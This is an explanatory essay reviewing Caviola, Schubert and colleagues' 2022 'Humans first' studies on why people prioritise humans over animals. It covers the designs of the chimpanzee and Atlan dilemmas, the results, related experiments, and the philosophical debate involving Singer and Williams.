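# "Humans first": research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues on why people value humans above animals

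## What did the "Humans first" paper set out to explain?

Most people would save a human over an animal if they could save only one. Surveys confirm this but leave the reason unclear. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) calls this attitude moral anthropocentrism, the view that humans should have moral priority over other beings, and reports six studies of why people hold it. One possible reason is that humans have more advanced minds. Another is simply that they are human, in which case people would still put them first even if an animal were just as intelligent. We can't separate these explanations by observing everyday life, since nearly every human has a more advanced mind than nearly every animal.

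The second possibility is called *speciesism* in moral philosophy. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it widely known through his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*, which argued that discounting an animal's interests because of its species is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Both men used the word as a criticism. Psychologists need a neutral definition, in which speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight merely because of its species, whether or not that is wrong. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* distinguishes the moral claim that species alone doesn't justify different treatment from the experimentally testable hypothesis that species alone drives people's attitudes.

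The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society values for their own sake. Most people include dogs and chimpanzees in it, so the argument about anthropocentrism is mostly about moral status, which is how much a being matters for its own sake.

The view that humans matter more because of their minds faces what philosophers call the problem of marginal cases. Infants and people with severe cognitive impairments lack some of the abilities that are supposed to make humans special, and some animals surpass them, yet hardly anyone concludes that these people matter less than a chimpanzee. Singer takes this as a sign that people prioritize humans because of their species rather than their minds. Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon argue instead that an impaired human has full moral status because he or she belongs to a species whose typical members have advanced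 minds.

No experiment can settle who is right about that, and Caviola and colleagues don't claim that one can. They see two more modest uses for the psychology. If people turned out to put humans first because of something that philosophers agree is morally irrelevant, the case for human priority would weaken. And a philosopher who defends common sense by appeal to some principle has a problem if common sense isn't based on that principle. The second use looks safer, because the first requires philosophers to agree on what is irrelevant, and they don't agree about species membership.

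### The authors and Schubert's part

Lucius Caviola, the first author, was then in the psychology department at Harvard. Stefan Schubert and Guy Kahane worked at the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Oxford, and Nadira Faber held posts there and at the University of Exeter. According to the author statement, all four planned the studies, interpreted the data and wrote the paper, while Caviola also collected and analysed the data and wrote the first draft. The statement doesn't include who contributed which ideas.

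Much of Schubert's other research is on the psychology of effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He and Caviola also wrote a book on the subject. In 2019, they worked with Faber on how people judge human extinction. "Humans first" also uses survey experiments to study a question that philosophers had posed, this time about the distinction people draw between humans and animals.

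### What earlier studies had found

Psychologists began studying the topic late. In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a post on the Uehiro Centre's blog, Caviola reports that a search of psychology journals found fewer than 30 publications on speciesism and human-animal relations in 70 years, compared with almost 3,000 on racism.

Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019) introduced the Speciesism Scale in *The moral standing of animals*. People rate how far they agree with six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". Over five studies, they found that people's scores were stable across four weeks, correlated with racism, sexism and homophobia, and predicted charitable donations and food choices. They also found that people valued some species less than others even after the analysis controlled for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. For example, Caviola reports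 that participants were much more willing to help a severely mentally disabled human than a chimpanzee, even when they believed the chimpanzee was more intelligent and more capable of suffering.

Adjusting afterwards for people's beliefs about animals' minds is a fairly weak test, though. People tend to rate an animal's mind lower when they eat the animal, so the ratings may partly result from the attitude that researchers want to explain. A stronger design tells people in advance what mental capacities the humans and animals have, and then asks them to choose between them.

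*Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?* (Caviola, Kahane and colleagues, 2020) went some way towards this, though it was about harming rather than helping. Schubert wasn't an author, but the paper thanks him for comments. In ten studies with 4,662 participants, the researchers asked when it is permissible to harm a few to save many. Participants in the first study read about a virus that is about to kill 100 individuals, where the only way to find a vaccine is to infect ten healthy individuals of the same species. When asked how many lives this would have to save to be permissible, 65% of those who had read about humans answered that it is never right, compared with between 25% (pigs) and 39% (squirrels) of those who had read about animals.

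Their eighth study comes closest to "Humans first". One group of participants judged killing ten chimpanzees to save 100 chimpanzees, and another judged killing ten severely cognitively impaired patients to save 100 such patients. Participants rated the chimpanzees' minds as more advanced than the patients' and the two as about equally able to suffer. Yet they judged killing the patients more harshly, giving it an average of 3.47 on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), compared with 4.43 for killing the chimpanzees. Mental sophistication did have an effect in a further study with a single invented extraterrestrial species, where people found the sacrifice somewhat more acceptable when its members had basic minds (about 4.4) than when they had advanced ones (about 3.9). Whether the extraterrestrials could suffer made no detectable difference, which is surprising if people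 mainly care about suffering.

The preference also seems to depend on age. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks and colleagues asked five- to nine-year-olds and adults which of two sinking boats they would save. When the choice was between one human and one dog, 85% of adults saved the human but only 35% of children did; 28% of children saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the human, well short of the "almost all" in the paper's abstract. Children and adults held similar beliefs about how intelligent and how sentient humans, dogs and pigs are, so those beliefs don't fully account for the gap. Wilks and colleagues suggest that adults have absorbed a socially shared ideology, but say they don't know whether the children's weaker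 preference for humans comes from speciesism or from something else.

None of these results counters the argument made by Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon. An impaired patient still belongs to a species with advanced minds, and a participant might protect the patient for that reason.

### Four explanations and one dose of medicine

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a medicine left, and two patients will die without it. One is an unusually clever chimpanzee, and the other is a human with a cognitive impairment and a lower mental capacity than the chimpanzee. Caviola and colleagues use "mental capacity" to mean abilities such as language, planning, self-awareness, moral judgment and complex emotion. They treat the capacity to feel pain separately, and in this example both patients can feel pain equally.

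According to the individual mental capacity principle, a being matters more if its own mind is more advanced. Someone who reasons this way should give the dose to the chimpanzee, and should have no preference if the two minds were equally advanced.

Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon answer with the species-typical mental capacity principle, which says that how much a being matters depends on the mind typical of its species. On this principle, the human gets the dose however clever this particular chimpanzee is, because typical humans have more advanced minds than typical chimpanzees.

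The remaining two explanations are both forms of speciesism. Species-relativism is the view that members of every species should put their own species first, much as parents everywhere may put their own children first. Some philosophers use "relativism" differently, but here it doesn't imply any doubt that there are moral truths. According to species-relativism, a human doctor should save the human, but a chimpanzee who had the dose should save the chimpanzee. Pro-human species-absolutism is the view that humans are worth more than other beings whoever is choosing, so even the chimpanzee should give the dose to the human.

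As long as the doctor is human, every explanation except individual mental capacity predicts that people will favor saving the human. The plain version of the case can therefore show little more than that people don't go by individual mental capacity alone. To test the species-typical principle, researchers need a non-human species whose ordinary members are as intelligent as humans. To separate relativism from absolutism, they need a non-human rescuer who can tell right from wrong. No known animal fits either description well, so the paper uses extraterrestrials called Atlans, adapted from a 2012 experiment by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery. One study adds a second invented species, the Bredlans.

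Caviola and colleagues hypothesized that both mental capacity and speciesism play a role, so how far a preference shifts often matters in their results, as well as which way it points. After a surprise in Study 2, they added another possible explanation, anti-animal species-absolutism. This is a suggested bias against beings that people see as animals, beyond what differences in mental capacity would explain.

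Comparing humans and animals with equal mental capacities favors speciesism as an explanation, because any remaining preference for humans tends to be attributed to it. Wilks and colleagues note, for instance, that humans are typically more socially embedded than animals. A participant who saves the impaired human because the family would grieve isn't going by species alone, but can give the same answer on the scale as someone who is.

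### How the six studies worked

In all six studies, the researchers gave dilemmas to US participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited through Positly, a service that screens these workers by blocking duplicate and suspicious internet addresses and requiring at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 96%. Participants earned between $0.60 and $0.85. Strictly, then, the paper's claims about "people" are claims about American online workers, whose average age was around 40.

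| Study | What the researchers varied | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Individual mental capacity of chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans | 296 | 250 |
| 1b | Individual mental capacity, up to above-human levels | 308 | 253 |
| 2 | Typical mental capacity of the non-human species | 614 | 559 |
| 3a | Whether the rescuer is a human or a chimpanzee | 503 | 394 |
| 3b | Whether the rescuer is a human or an Atlan | 225 | 214 |
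| 4 | Atlan or monkey, and helping or harming | 271 | 249 |

In the dilemmas, two beings usually need urgent help and only one can get it. The exceptions are Study 3a, where trapped groups need food, and half of Study 4, which is about harming a non-human to help a human. Participants rate what someone should do, ethically, on a scale from 1 to 7, where the ends mean definitely prioritizing one side or the other. The midpoint, 4, means that both choices are equally right in Studies 1a, 1b and 3a, and that one should flip a coin in Studies 2, 3b and 4. These aren't quite the same answer, since a person can think both choices are permissible without thinking that fairness requires a coin flip.

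Caviola and colleagues then analyse the answers in two ways. They compare the number of participants on the human side of the midpoint with everyone else, including those who chose the midpoint. They also test whether the average answer differs from the midpoint, 4. These methods can give different results. If 45% of participants lean towards the human and the other 55% choose the midpoint, the average participant "prioritises humans" even though most participants favour neither side.

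With both methods, the researchers infer that participants see the individual they prioritise as morally more important. Later in the paper, they note that this inference may fail, because parents can save their own child first without believing that the child has a higher moral status than other children. The inference is weakest for species-relativism, which resembles family loyalty more than a ranking of beings.

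The researchers preregistered every study except Study 4, meaning they recorded their hypotheses beforehand. This makes it harder to present a chance pattern as a prediction. They describe the anti-animal hypothesis, the main focus of Study 4, as exploratory.

The abstract gives the total sample as N = 2,217, which is the number of people recruited. The samples analysed add up to 1,919, about 13% fewer, mostly because some participants failed attention or comprehension checks. Study 3a had the most exclusions, 109 of its 503 participants. Excluding this many people could affect the results if those who misread the task also held different views about animals, so Caviola and colleagues repeated the analyses of Studies 1a and 3a without excluding anyone. The pattern of results stayed the same.

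## Do people put humans first because humans have more advanced minds?

In Studies 1a and 1b, Caviola and colleagues tested the individual mental capacity principle, which predicts that people will stop favouring humans when an animal's mind is just as advanced.

### Humans and chimpanzees with equal minds

Participants in Study 1a first read about real research showing that some chimpanzees are more capable than scientists had assumed. They then imagined a project in which scientists watch cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees solve puzzles. Both species included individuals with "lower mental capacity" and "higher mental capacity." Those at the lower level communicate only in a rudimentary way, act on impulse, and aren't self-aware. They can't plan, tell right from wrong, or feel grief or guilt. Those at the higher level have some language and self-awareness and a basic sense of right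 and wrong. They can make simple plans and feel grief and guilt. The researchers told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same mental capacities, and that all of them could feel pain equally.

Each participant then answered six dilemmas about two patients with a lethal disease and medicine for only one.

| First patient | Second patient | Chose the first | Equally right | Chose the second |
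|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-capacity human | Lower-capacity chimpanzee | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Lower-capacity human | Higher-capacity chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Higher-capacity human | Lower-capacity chimpanzee | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Higher-capacity human | Higher-capacity chimpanzee | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Higher-capacity human | Lower-capacity human | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |
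| Higher-capacity chimpanzee | Lower-capacity chimpanzee | 48.0% | 51.2% | 0.8% |

When the human and the chimpanzee had equally advanced minds, more than three quarters of participants chose the human. Two thirds still did when the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind. Raising the chimpanzee's mental capacity lowered the share choosing the human by 8 to 11 percentage points, but species mattered more. Almost half of participants (48.0%) saved the higher-capacity chimpanzee over a lower-capacity chimpanzee, but only 13.6% saved it over a human with that same lower capacity.

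Before the dilemmas, participants rated all four kinds of mind from 0 to 100. To learn how people choose once they accept that the minds are equal, Caviola and colleagues excluded the 41 people who rated chimpanzees' minds at least five points below those of humans at the same level. Including everyone gave the same pattern.

### Chimpanzees with human-level minds

Even the higher-capacity chimpanzees in Study 1a had much lower mental capacities than an ordinary adult human. Someone might think, roughly as Kant did, that only autonomous moral agents have full moral status. On that view neither patient qualifies, so the study doesn't show what such a person would do if the chimpanzee did qualify.

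Study 1b therefore included patients with above-human-level minds as well as animal-level and human-level ones. Participants read about research on enhancing human cognition and the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees. Nine of the 15 dilemmas were between a human and a chimpanzee, and Caviola and colleagues averaged these in groups of three, according to which patient had the more advanced mind. On average, 85.0% of participants chose the human when the human's mind was more advanced, 70.0% when the minds were equal and 53.3% when the chimpanzee's was more advanced. In the last group, 28.9% chose the chimpanzee and 17.8% thought both choices equally right.

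The 53.3% who chose the human in Study 1b weren't a statistically significant majority (p = .29, 95% interval about 47% to 59%). So Study 1a supports the abstract's statement that most participants put humans first even when the animals had more advanced minds, but Study 1b supports it only weakly. Still, almost twice as many people in Study 1b chose the human as chose the chimpanzee, and the average answer (3.26, where 4 is neutral) leaned towards the human. In their discussion of the study, Caviola and colleagues mistakenly write that 53.3% prioritised the chimpanzee.

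The 53.3% figure also averages two comparisons that people may well feel differently about. One is between a chimpanzee with a human-level mind and a human with an animal-level mind. The other is between a chimpanzee cleverer than any human and an ordinary person.

### Does it matter what is typical of the species?

Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon could accept all of these results, since even a brilliant chimpanzee belongs to a species with simpler minds than ours. Study 2 used the Atlans to test whether people value individuals according to how advanced their species' minds are.

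One group of participants read that typical Atlans have complex language, culture and politics, as humans do, but that a few are severely mentally disabled and have minds like a typical monkey's. A second group read that typical Atlans have basic minds but that a few have advanced minds. A third group read about monkeys, a few of which have advanced minds. Someone who follows the species-typical principle should give an Atlan with a basic mind more weight in the first description, where it is a disabled member of an intelligent species, than in the second, where it is typical of its species.

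The percentages below average the four dilemmas in which participants chose between helping a human and helping a non-human.

| Non-human species | Participants | Favoured the human | Flip a coin | Favoured the non-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlans, typically advanced | 187 | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Atlans, typically basic | 181 | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% |
| Monkeys | 191 | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% |

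Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference between the two Atlan groups in any dilemma. They write that their findings "rule out" the species-typical principle as an explanation of why people put humans first, but I think this combines two claims that should be assessed separately.

The principle can't be the whole explanation. A typically advanced Atlan has mental abilities equal to a human's, so the principle gives no reason to prefer the human. Yet far more participants favoured the human than the Atlan.

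The evidence that a species' typical mind makes no difference at all is much weaker. The two Atlan groups differed by about 5 percentage points in the direction the principle predicts. With groups of this size, the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly -5 to +15 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to matter. The researchers would have needed around 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a real 5-point difference.

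Caviola and colleagues also checked only whether participants remembered the typical Atlan's abilities, and they acknowledge that some may have misjudged individual Atlans. If participants pictured each Atlan as closer to its species' norm than described, the gap between the groups should have grown, so that mistake can't explain why the gap was small. But a contrast effect could explain it, because an advanced Atlan may seem especially impressive when its species is simple. That would hide some of the penalty for belonging to that species.

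The preference for humans disappeared on average in one dilemma, where participants chose between a human with a basic mind and an Atlan with an advanced one. The average answer was 4.03 if Atlans were typically advanced and 3.88 if they were typically basic, where 4 means flipping a coin. Many participants still clearly favoured one side or the other, as the answers had a standard deviation of about 2 on a seven-point scale. Participants favoured the same human much more strongly over an advanced monkey (2.80). Caviola and colleagues hadn't expected people to treat monkeys so much worse than Atlans, and they returned to this gap in Study 4.

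### Could participants have imagined hidden abilities?

Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that a participant might accept that a human and a chimpanzee have equal minds overall but still picture the human as better at something important. For example, someone who imagines that the human is better at moral judgment and the chimpanzee at practical reasoning might save the human because of its moral judgment rather than its species.

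The researchers think this is unlikely. They told participants that the capacities were exactly the same and described a range of intellectual, emotional and moral abilities. The lower-capacity humans in Study 1a also had severe impairments, which makes hidden abilities unlikely. Caviola and colleagues don't believe that an impaired human's capacities are identical to any animal's. They used the word "exact" because a phrase like "broadly equivalent" would have invited participants to look for differences.

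This reply works well for the severely impaired humans but less well for Study 1b, where both patients could have minds at or above the normal human level. A single rating from 0 to 100 can't show whether participants thought two minds were alike in every respect.

*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, by Kahane and Caviola, describes an experiment with 203 people that gives a better answer. One group judged killing ten puppies to save 100 puppies, and another judged killing ten patients in a persistent vegetative state to save 100 such patients. Although the patients had permanently lost the capacity to feel pleasure or pain, participants judged killing them more harshly (3.10, against 3.80 for the puppies, where lower means more wrong). It's hard to see what hidden ability could explain that. Participants may have been thinking of who the patients used to be, or of their families,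 and Kahane and Caviola concede that they can't completely rule out some other human property that people value.

Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, raise two different objections to dilemmas of this kind. If people must save either a human or an animal, every answer favours one species, and an answer may reflect how useful the individual is rather than how much it matters. The first objection has little force here, because participants could choose to flip a coin or say that both choices were equally right, and many did. The second is harder to dismiss. Piazza (2026), in a reply with the same main title, calls the 2022 studies the most effective experimental test of speciesism in Singer's sense, because they set humans against animals of equal capacity.

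### A later test with children and adults

In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues repeated the basic comparison with a simpler story. Three of the four researchers who wrote "Humans first" worked on this paper, but Schubert did not. Participants heard that a magical snowfall long ago had made some people and monkeys really smart and others much less smart. Only the smart ones could speak, solve difficult puzzles or plan for the future, but all of them could feel pain and emotion equally. Participants then chose which of two sinking boats to save, or said that they couldn't decide.

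The US sample had 64 adults and 58 children, and the Spanish sample had 91 adults and 94 children. All the children were aged six to ten. In the table, a value of -1 would mean that everyone saved the first individual, and +1 that everyone saved the second.

| Choice | US adults | Spanish adults | US children | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart person or less smart monkey | -0.77 | -0.71 | 0.12 | -0.27 |
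| Smart person or smart monkey | -0.62 | -0.60 | -0.14 | -0.18 |
| Less smart person or less smart monkey | -0.58 | -0.56 | 0.03 | -0.22 |
| Less smart person or smart monkey | -0.16 | -0.16 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Smart person or "super smart" monkey | -0.20 | -0.09 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Smart person or less smart person | -0.50 | -0.37 | 0.00 | -0.31 |
| Smart monkey or less smart monkey | -0.52 | -0.48 | -0.19 | -0.34 |

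Adults in both countries clearly favoured the person over the monkey when the two were equally smart. But when they chose between a less smart person and a smart monkey, their preference for the person was too small to distinguish from zero in samples of this size. The effects of species and mental capacity nearly cancelled out, much as they did for the basic human and the advanced Atlan.

This makes one of the 2022 conclusions look too strong. Caviola and colleagues wrote that species membership "trumps" mental capacity, and in Study 1a it did. But the smartest chimpanzees in that study had only some language skills, while the smart monkeys in the snow story could talk and plan. How much species outweighs mental capacity probably depends on how big the difference in capacity is.

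Children favoured people less than adults did even when the minds were equal, so their weaker preference can't come only from caring less about intelligence. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism grows stronger with age. However, they compared people of different ages rather than following the same children over time. They also tested US children over video calls while US adults filled in an online survey, so part of the gap could come from the method.

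In Spain, the researchers also asked adults to choose between one smart person and five less smart monkeys, and the adults were close to evenly split (-0.15). In the 2021 boat study, most adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs. The animals and samples differed, but the wide gap suggests that the strength of the preference depends heavily on how researchers frame the choice.

### A double standard about intelligence

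People may also give intelligence more weight in animals than in humans. In Study 1a, 48.0% of participants chose the more capable of two chimpanzees, but only 32.4% chose the more capable of two humans. In Study 1b the figures were 61.7% and 51.4%. Study 2 showed a similar difference for both kinds of Atlan and for monkeys.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that this double standard is itself speciesist. Singer had made the same point about ranking animals by intelligence while exempting humans. In Study 1a, people who scored higher on the Speciesism Scale were more likely to favour the more capable chimpanzee, but their scores were unrelated to how they chose between two humans, which fits this reading. Alternatively, participants may not have wanted to tell a researcher that a disabled person's life matters less. Still, about half of those in Study 1b chose the more capable human, so many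 people don't treat all humans as equals in these dilemmas.

The 2025 results don't clearly support the double standard. US adults favoured the smarter individual almost equally among people (-0.50) and monkeys (-0.52), and the gap in Spain was small. Caviola and colleagues call the earlier evidence weak and "nonrobust". That seems a bit harsh, because the difference appeared in three separate samples in 2022. The later experiments had fewer than 100 adults per country and only three possible answers, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

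### Killing and suffering

Most of these dilemmas are about saving lives, and species may matter less when the harm is pain. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) compared judgments about death and pain. In its third experiment, 163 British psychology students read about criminals who had captured pairs of victims. One group judged painless killings and the other judged torture that the victims survived. The students considered every pairing of a person, an orangutan, a dog, an octopus, a cow, a pigeon and an ant, and answered questions such as which act was worse and which criminal to stop. They then rated how well each victim could think and feel.

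Myers and colleagues tested whether knowing that a victim was human helped to predict the judgments after accounting for how much the students thought each victim could feel. They compared models with and without species using a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are under one model than under another. For killing, the Bayes factor in favour of including species was about 50 billion. For torture it was 0.19, so the data were about five times more likely under the model without species.

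These numbers make the contrast look bigger than it was. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, and the direct comparison between killing and torture showed only a small difference. The experiment also included only one human victim, described just as a person. The ratings of feeling covered empathy, compassion and guilt as well as pain. Since people tend to see these three emotions as human, the ratings may already have captured some of what makes a victim seem human, leaving less for species to explain.

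The other two experiments give mixed support. Among 149 North Americans, those asked about animals thought torture was worse than killing, while those asked about humans thought killing was worse. When 161 students judged 11 specific kinds of people, such as a baby, an athlete or a bus driver, they rated torture as worse for seven and neither act as clearly worse for the other four. They still leaned more strongly towards torture being worse for animals.

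All three experiments rely on the minds that participants attributed to the victims, so they are weaker tests of the effect of species alone than Studies 1a and 1b. But if the difference between killing and suffering is real, the life-saving dilemmas in "Humans first" measured the preference for humans where it is strongest. Study 2 asked about saving lives, treating illness and relieving pain together, so it can't show whether participants would have favoured humans less if only pain had been at stake.

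## Do people think everyone should put humans first, and is that a prejudice?

In the dilemmas so far, a human always made the choice, so the answers fit both species-relativism (each species should put its own first) and pro-human absolutism (everyone should put humans first). To distinguish the two views, Caviola and colleagues changed the rescuer in Studies 3a and 3b.

### A chimpanzee with food to give

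Participants in Study 3a read about scientists studying fairly clever chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans of similar ability. An accident traps some of each inside the building, and only one rescuer can get food to them. The rescuer must give it either to the humans or to the chimpanzees. Some participants read about a human rescuer and others about a chimpanzee. All participants read that these humans and chimpanzees had a basic sense of right and wrong.

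When participants had to pick one side, 79% said that the human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said that the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. Most participants accepted that a chimpanzee should put chimpanzees first, as species-relativism predicts, but if relativism fully explained these answers, the two figures would be about equal. On the seven-point scale, the average answer was 2.90 for the human rescuer, which clearly favoured the humans, and 3.85 for the chimpanzee, which is statistically indistinguishable from the neutral 4.

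Caviola and colleagues take this gap as a sign that pro-human absolutism also plays a part. But participants may expect less of a chimpanzee. Someone who doubts that chimpanzees can have duties might answer that either choice is fine, without believing that humans are worth more.

The exclusions add to this worry. The final sample had 226 people in the human version and 168 in the chimpanzee version. If the two groups started out at about the same size, the human version lost around 25 people and the chimpanzee version more than 80. The most common mistake on the comprehension check was thinking that the question was about whether a human or a chimpanzee is more moral. Many participants apparently struggled to see a chimpanzee as facing a moral choice. The researchers added the excluded people back in, but that doesn't solve this problem.

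### Humans, Atlans and Bredlans

Study 3b avoids much of this difficulty by using a rescuer with a fully human-level mind. Its three species, humans, Atlans and Bredlans, are equally intelligent. One group of 104 participants judged what a human rescuer should do, and another group of 110 judged what an Atlan should do.

| Choice | Rescuer | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
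| Human or Atlan | Human | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Human | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Atlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

Flipping a coin was the most common answer in five of the six dilemmas. The exception was the dilemma in which a human chooses between saving a human and an Atlan, where a majority saved the human. Caviola and colleagues write that flipping a coin was the most common answer in all six, which doesn't match their own table.

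The evidence for relativism is strong. Almost half of participants said that an Atlan should save a fellow Atlan over a Bredlan, but hardly anyone thought that a human should prefer either.

The researchers' main evidence for absolutism is that 55.8% of participants wanted a human to save a human over an Atlan, while only 40.1% wanted an Atlan to save an Atlan over a human. This gap too could mean that people expect less loyalty from Atlans. We can check this using the cases where the alternative was a Bredlan, in which 48.1% wanted the human to save a human and 45.5% wanted the Atlan to save an Atlan. Participants seem to expect almost as much loyalty from Atlans as from humans, so weaker expectations probably explain only a small part of the gap in this study. They could still explain much more of the gap in Study 3a.

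The cleanest test of absolutism is the Atlan's choice between saving a human and saving a Bredlan. The Atlan belongs to neither species, so it has no reason to favor either out of loyalty, and humans and Bredlans have equally advanced minds. Only someone who thinks humans are worth more has a clear reason to say the Atlan should save the human. Most participants (71.8%) said it should flip a coin, while 18.2% chose the human and 10.0% the Bredlan.

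Those percentages represent about 20 and 11 people. The average answer leaned slightly towards the human (3.74, p = .03), but among the 31 people who took a side, a split of 20 to 11 could easily be chance (p ≈ .15). Some of the 20 may also have answered carelessly. In the same group, 6.3% said that an Atlan should save a Bredlan over another Atlan, which none of the explanations predicts.

Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that only a minority openly held that everyone should put humans first. They suggest that this tendency may be mostly implicit, and that many people would reject it if someone pointed it out to them.

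They had also expected religious participants to be more absolutist, because some religions give humanity a special place in the cosmos. Neither religious affiliation nor how central religion was to participants' lives was related to their answers. However, there were so few absolutist answers that the study could have missed a real link.

### Is there a bias against animals as such?

Study 4 followed up a surprising result from Study 2, in which participants treated monkeys much worse than Atlans with equally simple minds. Half the participants chose between helping a human and helping an Atlan or a monkey. The other half decided whether to help a human when the only way to do so was to harm an Atlan or a monkey.

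| | Atlan | Monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Would help the human instead | 63.3% | 81.8% |
| Would harm the non-human to help the human | 35.1% | 57% |

Participants gave typical Atlans and typical monkeys similar ratings for mental capacity (43 and 40, where a typical human is 100) and for how human-like they are (45 and 46). But they saw monkeys as much more clearly animals (6.5 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for Atlans). This fits the anti-animal species-absolutism that Caviola and colleagues had proposed.

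But they call this bias exploratory, since they only thought of it after Study 2, and say the evidence for it is clearly weaker than for their other factors. Other explanations they offer are that people may feel a special obligation towards extraterrestrials, or find it harder to imagine a highly intelligent monkey than a highly intelligent alien. Some other difference between the two species that the researchers didn't control for could also be responsible.

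The ratings can't rule these out. Participants rated typical members of each species, while one of the two dilemmas was about unusually advanced individuals. A stronger test would check whether the people who see Atlans as more animal-like also treat them worse. The researchers also expected the gap between monkeys and Atlans to be wider for harming than for helping, but found no reliable difference.

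The figures for harming aren't directly comparable with those for helping. Both options in the helping dilemmas were actions, whereas participants in the harming dilemmas could do nothing and so harm no one. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. Caviola and colleagues expect that participants would have favoured the human much more strongly if they had been forced to harm one of the two.

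### How the explanations fit together

Caviola and colleagues combine their results in a framework with four paths, two of which lead directly to a lower moral status for animals. People see that an animal belongs to another species and value that species less, or they see that it has a simpler mind and value simpler minds less.

Speciesism indirectly lowers the value people place on animals in two ways. It leads people to underestimate animals' minds and so to value animals less. It also leads them to give mental capacity more weight when judging animals than when judging humans.

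The evidence for the first indirect path comes from earlier research, and the exclusions in Study 1a were meant to remove that path's influence. The second path is the double standard about intelligence, which the 2025 experiments didn't clearly reproduce. The researchers leave open how strong each path is. If the framework is right, though, teaching people how clever animals are would weaken only part of their preference for humans.

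### Where the argument needs a moral premise

The paper ends with the conclusion that moral anthropocentrism is "partly driven by prejudice". The reasoning has two premises:

1. Part of the preference for humans comes from regarding humans as worth more simply because they are human, or animals as worth less simply because they are animals.
2. It is unjustified to rank beings in this way.

The first claim is psychological, and it rests on the weakest evidence in the paper: a small lean towards humans in Study 3b and an exploratory finding in Study 4. Caviola and colleagues overstate this evidence when they write that their studies "demonstrate" the conclusion. The second claim is moral, so no experiment can establish it, and they say only that such a ranking "clearly seems like a bias". Many philosophers would agree, but someone who believes that humans have a unique worth would not.

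Schubert and colleagues are more lenient towards relativism, which they compare to loyalty to one's family or country. An American who says "America first" can accept a French person saying "France first", whereas American exceptionalists believe that Americans are superior no matter who is judging.

But a loyalty doesn't become acceptable just because you think others should have the same loyalty to their own group. A white person who puts white people first is still racist even if he thinks black people should put black people first. Family loyalty also usually grows out of a shared life, and most humans are strangers to one another. The paper cites research in which a significant number of people would save their own pet over a foreign tourist, which suggests that a close relationship can outweigh species.

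Peter Singer's charge of prejudice applies to relativism too. The charge rests on the principle that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, stresses that this principle doesn't require treating everyone alike. Singer accepts, for example, that death can be a greater loss to a being that is aware of its own life over time, so the principle lets him save an ordinary human over an ordinary chimpanzee. It is much harder to reconcile the principle with saving a human over an Atlan whose mind and prospects are just as rich, whichever species the rescuer belongs to.

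Hopster also uses the word "species-relativism", but for the view that species differ in morally relevant ways, which can justify giving their interests different consideration. Singer is a species-relativist in that sense, though he opposes species-relativism in the sense used by Caviola and colleagues.

### Williams on loyalty to one's species

The most famous defence of favouring humans is Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice*. Williams thinks critics of speciesism wrongly assume that people who favour humans must believe humans matter more from the point of view of the universe. He argues that there is no such point of view, and that the preference need only express that humans matter more "to us".

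He also thinks the comparison with racism fails. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of black people, because race alone didn't look like a reason. But "it's a human being" does look like a reason by itself, since we send help to people trapped in a burning building without asking about their mental abilities.

To show that loyalty to a species makes sense as a moral idea, Williams imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable and better than us at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would resist under a slogan such as "Defend humanity", and we would understand their appeal. He argues that we already rely on this kind of loyalty but never have to spell it out, because no other animal can make the same appeal for its own species.

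An Atlan could, and Williams's argument allows for that. In the terms of "Humans first", he defends relativism and rejects absolutism, so he agrees with the researchers about absolutism, and his dispute is with Singer.

Singer replies that racism and sexism could be defended in the same way, as Hopster (2022) reports in *Science and Speciesism*. Williams's answer is that oppressed humans can speak for themselves and demand reasons, while animals can't, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. But this answer doesn't apply to Atlans, who could demand reasons too. Williams himself says that intelligent aliens would raise a new kind of question.

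His story also gets some of its force from the threat to human culture. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) applies his closing question, "Which side are you on?", to an alien attack. The need to take sides is much less obvious when a peaceful Atlan and a human both need medicine.

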